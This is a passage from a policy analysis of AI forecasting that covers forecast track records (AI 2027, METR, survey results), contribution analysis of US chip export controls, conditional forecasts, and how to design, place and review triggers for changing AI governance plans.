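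Company forecasts should also be checked against events. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's prediction of human-level AI, which some of the company's statements presented as more likely than not and others didn't. The paper forecasts that this prediction will be clearly false by mid-2027. It also makes a more specific forecast that by early 2027, AI systems will usually succeed at tasks that would take a full working day for a skilled research engineer without much background on the task. People can check this, though they may have to wait if a company keeps its best models to itself.

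### What moved the forecasts

The authors of *AI 2027* have changed their timelines several times, first to later dates and then to earlier ones.

| When | Change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation slipped to 2029, Lifland's to about 2032 | A better model, and progress slightly slower than expected |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's moved to mid-2028, Lifland's to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and more useful coding agents |
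| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher became likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Some newspapers reported the first change as larger than it was because they compared the scenario's dates with its authors' later medians. The scenario showed roughly the course of events its authors thought most likely, and the most likely year can differ from the median. If someone gives a 25 per cent chance to 2027, 20 per cent to 2028, 15 per cent to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. Comparing the two suggests a two-year delay even if the person's forecast hasn't changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected the reports. The authors accepted some responsibility, since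 they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently.

The revision in April mixed measurements with judgement. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR had improved its test and new models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon needed for full coding automation, measured at a stricter 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. So perhaps a third of an 18-month revision came from one person's impression of what full automation requires. The impression may be right, but later measurements of time horizons can't confirm it.

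The November revision followed a large surprise, when Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by an amount *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

The forecasters made their new forecast partly by filtering simulations from their old model. The model runs many simulations with different settings, and they kept those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those simulations, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

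The filter assumes that the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. That is doubtful because less than 4 per cent of even the most aggressive distribution matched the evidence. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. Several of the extrapolations use data or staff surveys from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

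Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

How far a planner should change their estimate depends on how much they trusted the old model. Suppose METR's methods had an 80 per cent chance of producing such a high estimate if the speed-up was real and a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't. After seeing the same report, a planner who started with the model's 4 per cent probability of a speed-up should go to 25 per cent, while one who had doubted the model and started at 20 per cent should go to 67 per cent.

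### Other forecasters' records

AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, about their forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and AI Futures Project.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
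| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents mostly forecast benchmark results well but were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory, expecting too little revenue and too much public concern. No single correction, such as assuming that everything happens faster, would have fixed both errors. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19 billion, whereas revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

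The error about public concern is a warning to planners whose proposals depend on voters being alarmed about AI. AI Futures Project made a similar mistake. In August it said that its forecast of public attention had been its biggest error, though it suspected that its survey measure was poor.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated the CBRN risk, and their written reasons support this, because many doubted that a model could help a novice. The forecasts alone are weak evidence, because if the three chances had been correct and independent, all three ratings would still have gone up about 12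 per cent of the time.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider group's forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

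The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd put the chance of AI solving one of the seven by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

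Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, but the forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. If a low score doubles in each period, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so a tiny gain on a hard test can be an early sign of a large one.

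Forecasters don't always underestimate the pace of change. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Their misses are also related, because mathematics, programming and revenue all depend on how good the models are. One surprise about the models can therefore make a dozen forecasts wrong in the same direction.

### The limits of a good record

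Planners care most about when human-level AI will arrive, but nobody has a track record on that question. As Sarma and colleagues point out, human-level AI has not arrived, so there are no resolved forecasts to score. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term forecasts. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores mean, so a planner can't pick the better long-range forecaster by who was right about SWE-bench.

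Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, when the exam was introduced in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and leading models then clustered in the high 80s. Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 41 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026, which leaves little room to measure progress in 2027. A harder test can replace it, but the new scores won't be directly comparable with the old forecasts.

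A model can also score well because it was trained on the test questions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when the company announced a new model's results. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping test questions private and using several measures. METR's study of Anthropic, for instance, combined benchmarks with interviews and internal data.

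Few outsiders have rebuilt the influential forecasting models or searched them for errors, though doing so can help. An outside critic showed that a graph the *AI 2027* team had shared didn't represent their model well, and the team accepted this. Sarma and colleagues, whose first draft came mostly from AI companies' models, want independent institutions to do such checking. They consider trends in compute and investment far more reliable than any specific date.

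### Finding out whether an action worked

A correct forecast of technology and politics doesn't show that a policy had its intended effect. The usual way to find out is to compare people who received a programme with similar people who didn't. We can't do this for US export controls, because there is no version of the United States without them to use as a comparison.

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for cases like this. It builds on a theory of change and asks whether a reasonable person would conclude, from the evidence, that the action made a difference. The steps are roughly these:

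1. State the effect in question and how large a contribution would be plausible.
2. Write out the theory of change, with its assumptions and the other things that could produce the same result.
3. Gather the existing evidence for each link.
4. Write the "contribution story" and look for its weakest links.
5. Collect more evidence about those links.
6. Revise the story, and repeat if necessary.

In contribution analysis, a claim that an action contributed to a result is credible if people carried out the action, the expected changes followed in the expected order, and other influences don't explain those changes better. The method doesn't usually measure how much of the result the action caused.

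AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of press reports, records that Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in late November 2026, after the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. The tighter controls were meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad.

| Expected change | Another explanation to rule out | Useful evidence |
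|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stops shipping to the four countries | Nvidia had too few chips to go round | Whether it still supplies similar countries that the rules don't cover |
| Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips | None: smuggling or stockpiles could prevent this change | The price of renting such chips in China |
| They train smaller models or run fewer experiments | They lack money or electricity | Compute used for new models, and companies' spending |
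| Chinese AI advances more slowly | They have lost access to American models to learn from | The pace of companies that relied less on those models |

The evidence so far supports the first row, since the halt came right after the rules. The second row is in doubt. A day later, the digest carried a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips not approved for export to China were in at least two Chinese data centres linked to Megaspeed, a company the United States has blacklisted. An evaluator would need to know when those chips arrived. If they came before November, they show that some chips got past the old rules, and the new ones might still work.

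The gap between the two countries would be a poor measure of the controls' success. On the index that AI Futures Project uses, leading models were gaining about 15 points a year in August, so China's seven-month lag equalled about 9 points. If American companies doubled their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lag would grow to about nine and a half months within a year, even if the controls had no effect. The evaluator should check whether Chinese progress has slowed compared with its own past, and whether it slowed most at the companies that had relied on data centres in Southeast Asia.

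Contribution analysis is easy to abuse, because an organisation that wants credit can always claim that it helped. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down the rival explanations and the expected evidence before the results come in, and by asking an opponent of the policy to challenge the claim. For the chip rules, that means recording rental prices and the size of Chinese training runs now.

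### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Contribution analysis works only after the fact, so planners choosing a policy need the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend, which estimate what will happen with the policy and without it.

A single forecast date, such as 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, assumes that nobody slows development, so it doesn't show how much a policy would delay the milestone. In an invented example, a forecaster might expect the milestone in November 2027 without a new policy, in December with tighter immigration rules for researchers, and in August 2028 with a cap on research compute. The cap would then delay the milestone by nine months and the immigration rules by one. If all three dates are a year too early because AI advances more slowly than the forecaster expected, the cap still delays the milestone by about nine months.

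The bare date remains useful for deciding when to start. It can't show which policy to start.

A conditional forecast can be right without showing that the condition causes the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a forecast that the economy is more likely to do badly if Democrats win an election. This could be right because a bad economy under a Republican president helps Democrats win, not because voting for Democrats harms the economy.

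AI policy is especially prone to this because governments tend to act when they are alarmed. The invented figures below show the chance of a serious AI accident within a year, with and without a safety rule.

| Conditions | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming year | 50% | 60% |
| Calm year | 10% | 15% |

The rule reduces the risk in both kinds of year. But suppose that 80 per cent of the years in which a government adopts the rule are alarming, compared with 10 per cent of the years in which it doesn't. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 42 per cent chance of an accident if the government adopts the rule and about 20 per cent if it doesn't. An official who relied on those two forecasts alone would wrongly reject the rule.

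The remedy is to ask for forecasts that hold the other conditions fixed, as the table does. Ten conditions that can each be true or false give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people. AI forecasters could work through them all, and Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But they were significantly worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Like human forecasters, they have also underestimated AI progress. Last summer, top forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. A conditional forecast about AI policy requires skill at both conditional questions and predicting AI progress.

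Scoring is also difficult because only one of the two futures happens. To avoid this problem, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, so they can check both halves of a forecast. It is unclear how well skill at forecasting the game will carry over to forecasting Congress.

Planners can sometimes set up a fair comparison. If ten data-centre operators volunteered for inspections and CAISI could afford to inspect only five, it could choose them at random. Forecasters would first predict how complete each group's chip records would be after six months, and CAISI could then check both groups' records. Ten operators are too few to reveal a small effect, but an inspection method meant to support a treaty should have a large effect.

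## Setting triggers for changing the plan

If CAISI ran that comparison and found that inspections made no difference, someone would still have to stop paying for them. People who have built a programme rarely want to end it, and they can always ask for one more trial. Planners can make a change more likely by agreeing beforehand on triggers, which are observations that oblige them to reconsider or change an action. For example, CAISI could agree to end the inspections if the inspected operators' records are no more complete than the others' after six months.

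### Finding the assumptions that could fail

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for choosing what to watch. RAND developed it for the US Army, which was planning how it would fight up to 30 years ahead. After the Cold War ended, extrapolating from a single likely future no longer made sense. The method starts from an existing plan and looks for the assumptions that could make it fail if they turn out to be wrong. The table applies the method's five steps to the practice inspection in the sample roadmap.

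| Step | Practice inspection |
|---|---|
| List the important assumptions | Dangerous training needs large data centres |
| Work out how each could fail | Developers learn to train across many small sites |
| Choose signposts, which are early signs of failure | A developer trains a mid-sized model this way |
| Take shaping actions, which make failure less likely | Public funders stop supporting research on this kind of training |
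| Take hedging actions, which prepare for failure | The chip registry covers small sites from the start |

An assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly if it turned out to be false. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing". If the list is too long, planners can rank the assumptions by multiplying each one's importance by the chance that it will fail. But Dewar and colleagues advise against shortening the list early, because planners who did so might once have crossed off the possibility that the threat to Europe would disappear.

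Under the roadmap, CAISI was to cancel the inspection if a developer trained a leading model across many small sites. By then the assumption behind the inspection would already have failed. Using a mid-sized model trained the same way as the trigger would give inspectors time to adapt.

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Technical assumptions tend to have better signposts than political ones. The Army assumed that its long-range weapons would stay effective, so it could watch for demonstrations of technology that defeated them. It also knew roughly how long such technology takes to reach the battlefield after a demonstration. But workshop participants could not find a single event that would show the Army losing its main role in keeping the world stable. Even if the United Nations stepped into three out of four conflicts, that would not prove it had taken over the Army's role.

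Political signposts can be specific. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet oil and gas, which might end if relations improved. Shell's planners therefore listed the people likely to lead Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and a particular economist. In 1985 Gorbachev brought that economist to Moscow as his chief adviser. Someone planning AI governance could likewise watch whom a president appoints to run AI policy instead of interpreting speeches.

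Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove their method works, because a fair test would require running a competing plan alongside it.

### Mapping when one action must replace another

Assumption-based planning protects a single plan, whereas adaptive policy pathways lay out several sequences of actions and show when planners would have to switch between them. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues demonstrated the approach on water management in the Dutch Rhine delta in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Every action has a "sell-by date", or adaptation tipping point, after which conditions have changed too much for it to meet its objective.

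The result looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, which planners only have to date roughly. Stations show where they can change to another line. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One of the four replacements works for only about five more years, while two others work for the rest of the century.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) finds the latest moment for a decision by counting back from the tipping point by the lead time of the next action. Suppose the United States and China agree to shut down their largest data centres for three months and check compliance from electricity records. The tipping point comes when they switch the data centres back on, because that check then stops working. The simpler monitoring equipment described earlier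 needs 12 months of development and six of trials, so someone has to decide to build it at least 15 months before the shutdown begins.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signs of changing conditions, such as the sea level, from signs of poor results, such as flood damage. Changing conditions usually show up earlier and more clearly, but damage is more convincing to the people who have to act. In AI, time horizons are a sign of changing conditions, and serious accidents are a sign of poor results. A planner who waits for accidents will find it easier to persuade a minister but will have less time to respond.

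### Matching the trigger to the policy

Sarma and colleagues recommend different triggers for different policies:

| Policy | Trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A demonstrated capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone can buy it |
| Jobs and education | Observed job losses, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these effects and adjust |
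| Research, infrastructure and training | None | These take years, so stopping and starting is costly |

Officials setting security policy have to judge both what a model can do and whether that capability helps attackers more than defenders. To do this before a release, they need access to unreleased models and staff who can test them. The advice on jobs assumes that disruption takes years. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within months, retraining programmes that waited for employment figures would be too slow.

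### Two sample triggers and the evidence

Sarma and colleagues say, for example, that planners should revise any strategy that assumes long timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

If "multiweek" means at least two 40-hour weeks, the first trigger is a time horizon of 80 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Time horizons would reach 80 hours in May 2027 if they kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in October 2027 if they doubled every seven months. Those dates assume a 50 per cent success rate. METR also publishes time horizons for an 80 per cent success rate, and a planner who required the higher rate would have to wait longer. Real projects also involve unclear instructions and changes of mind, which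 METR's tasks mostly leave out.

The second trigger is harder to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures look close to 50 per cent, but they measure success on particular assignments, not how much of OpenAI's research those assignments make up. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users, so the average depends on the mix of tasks. The task lengths are estimates. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures, and that people still set research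 priorities and judged which results to pursue.

METR's finding that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before is a different kind of measure, of the speed of progress. In the simple equations used earlier, a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI labour alone would require AI to do at least 78 per cent of research tasks. That would mean developers have already passed the second trigger, though by OpenAI's figures they may be well short of it.

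A usable trigger would name the tasks and who counts them. For example, an auditor could randomly sample the work a company's researchers did in 2025 and check whether AI could now complete half of it, measured in working hours, without help.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that METR's study bears on two questions: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson now expects automation much sooner but has become only moderately more confident in runaway acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. A planner should therefore set a separate trigger for each, finishing emergency plans when there is evidence of automation and considering whether to use them when there is evidence of runaway acceleration.

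### How early a trigger has to come

Haasnoot and colleagues' subtraction gives a date. If a capability grows at a steady rate, planners can turn the date into a level:

trigger level = critical level × 2^(−L/d)

If a response takes L months and the capability doubles every d months, the capability doubles L/d times during the response, so the trigger has to come L/d doublings before the critical level.

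| Time to respond | Trigger if d = 3.6 months | Trigger if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% of the critical level | 74% |
| 6 months | 31% | 55% |
| 12 months | 10% | 30% |
| 36 months | 0.1% | 3% |

Suppose a government wants a safety rule in force before AI systems reach a time horizon of 167 hours (one working month), and needs 12 months to introduce it. At the faster rate, it should have started when time horizons reached 17 hours. The best models are now at 27 hours, so the government is more than two months late. At the slower rate, the trigger is 51 hours, and the government has until about June 2027 to start.

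The last row shows that a trigger is useless when the response is too slow. For a law that takes three years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did, the trigger at the faster rate would have to be AI completing tasks of about ten minutes. No legislature would start writing a law for AI systems that can do a month's work because one had completed a ten-minute task. The government has to start without a trigger or find a faster response.

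Preparation also lets a government wait for much clearer evidence, which makes it less likely to impose the rule unnecessarily. If officials draft the rule in advance and can then bring it into force in three months, the trigger rises from 17 hours to 94.

L has to cover the whole delay, including the time before a response begins. If a company uses a model internally for three months before outsiders measure it, and officials take another month to agree on what the measurement means, L for a 12-month response is 16 months. At the faster rate, this lowers the trigger from 10 per cent of the critical level to less than 5 per cent. When nobody knows the doubling time, planners should use the shortest plausible one for cheap preparations and require stronger evidence for costly restrictions.

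Percentages can't keep doubling, so planners can apply the rule to the odds instead, meaning the number of successes per failure. On OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, the odds rose from 0.15 to 0.54 in seven months, doubling about every 3.8 months. A government that needed six months to respond before the success rate reached 50 per cent should have set its trigger at about 25 per cent.

Lewis (2026) raises the deeper objection in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units, as temperature does in degrees Celsius. A small rise in a score could therefore reflect a large improvement in what a model can do, or a large rise could reflect a small one. The placement rule can still work, because it only requires the measure to grow predictably towards the critical level. But someone still has to justify that level. If a model could already do serious damage at 60 hours, a trigger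 calculated from 167 hours would come too late, even if growth were steady.

### Should triggers be automatic?

The main argument for automatic triggers is that they make delay harder. When a model passes a threshold, the people who would lose money or status from a restriction will ask for more evidence. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows by nearly 80 per cent during a three-month delay. A threshold is also easier to agree on before anyone knows which company will reach it first.

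Sarma and colleagues doubt that such "trip wires" would work. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They point out that AI has passed professional exams, topped benchmarks meant to last for years and attracted users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Their own two examples only require planners to revise their assumptions.

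Governments had mostly not promised to act if AI passed a bar exam, so their inaction when it did is weaker evidence than it seems of what they would have done if they had promised. Still, many past milestones turned out to be poor signs of danger, and a government that had promised strict limits once AI passed a bar exam might have regretted it.

AI companies' safety frameworks are a better test because they contain commitments to strengthen protections once a model has specified dangerous capabilities. Developers can name thresholds in advance and later admit to reaching them, as OpenAI did when it raised its risk ratings in three areas.

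Anthropic's framework also shows the weaknesses of this approach. The 2026 version includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company publishes risk reports on its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The staff survey had problems with sample size and wording, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that a large acceleration was under way.

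Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR estimated that the pace had doubled overall, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold were a doubling, readers of the same study could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. An automatic rule would leave whoever interprets the number to settle that dispute, and a company's own framework gives that role to the company.

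The best compromise is to make the review automatic and leave most responses to judgement. Auckland Council describes something similar for coastal flooding. Once floods exceed an agreed frequency, the authorities have to take additional or different action, before severe damage occurs. Automatic action makes sense for measures that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as sending inspectors or requiring a report. A halt to training is expensive and hard to reverse, so someone accountable should decide on it.

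### Signs that only companies can see

Companies see many of the most important signs first. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the company's internal models makes the acceleration hard to deny. A trigger that relied on public scores might therefore have missed the acceleration.

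METR saw the internal data but could not publish much of it. Anthropic redacted it because the details might help rival developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't have settled every dispute.

A government could let companies keep the details secret but require them to give an outside auditor full access. The auditor would report only whether a company had passed an agreed threshold, how confident the auditor was, and what the main disagreement was. Mowshowitz supports the more forceful option of having Congress subpoena Anthropic.

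Companies may also try to stay just below a threshold. If passing 50 per cent automation triggered inspections, a company could divide its tasks differently and report 48 per cent. Dewar and colleagues warned about this problem of faked signposts. It is a reason for auditors to choose the sample of tasks themselves.

### False alarms

A single measurement makes a poor trigger. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the current rate of growth, time horizons take about 13 months to rise from the bottom of that range to the top. By November the best public models had reached up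 to 27 hours, close to the original prediction, although METR had changed its set of tasks.

Measurements can also change when the models don't. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical method had reduced its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A model that had passed an 80-hour trigger with an estimate of 90 hours could have dropped back to 72 hours.

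Requiring several signs before changing the plan reduces false alarms but misses more real dangers. Suppose there are three independent signs, each with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. If any one sign is enough to change the plan, the chance of detecting a real danger is about 99 per cent and the chance of a false alarm is about 27 per cent. If all three are required, those chances fall to about 51 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

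| Signs required | Chance of detecting a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% |
| Any two | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

A government could start a light review after one sign but require two before imposing a burdensome restriction. Real signs are not fully independent, however. A time horizon, a benchmark average and internal survey scores may all rise because one model is unusually good at coding, so at least one sign should come from a different source, such as an audit of finished research.

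Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish weak signals, which justify studying the next step, from strong ones, which justify taking it. When the Dutch Delta Programme saw signs that sea level might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it started new research and left its plan unchanged.

### Who has to review the plan

Triggers are useful only if someone is responsible for checking them. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* sets out the questions of who should monitor what, when and for whom. Dewar and colleagues note that planners are often the wrong people to monitor triggers. The Army's planners, for example, needed intelligence agencies to follow foreign technology.

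Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrived in the late 2020s. At the current rate, time horizons would grow tenfold between annual reviews and 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. The table gives an example for the American government, with illustrative levels.

| Policy | Trigger | What it requires | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule, already drafted | A time horizon of 94 hours, confirmed by a second test | A decision within two weeks on whether to issue it | The Commerce Secretary, advised by CAISI |
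| Inspections of large data centres | A developer trains a model across small sites with a tenth of the leading model's compute | A new practice inspection that includes small sites | CAISI |
| Income support | Office employment falls for two quarters while output grows | A proposal to Congress within a month | The Labor Department |
| Research grants | None | The normal budget process | The funding agency |

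The reviewer should have to publish a decision to keep, change or cancel the action, with reasons. If the Commerce Secretary decides to wait, he or she should specify which measurement would change that decision and when the next measurement is due, so that the review doesn't become another way to delay. A congressional committee or an inspector general should also check that the review took place, because an official who has publicly backed a policy has little reason to look for signs that it has failed.
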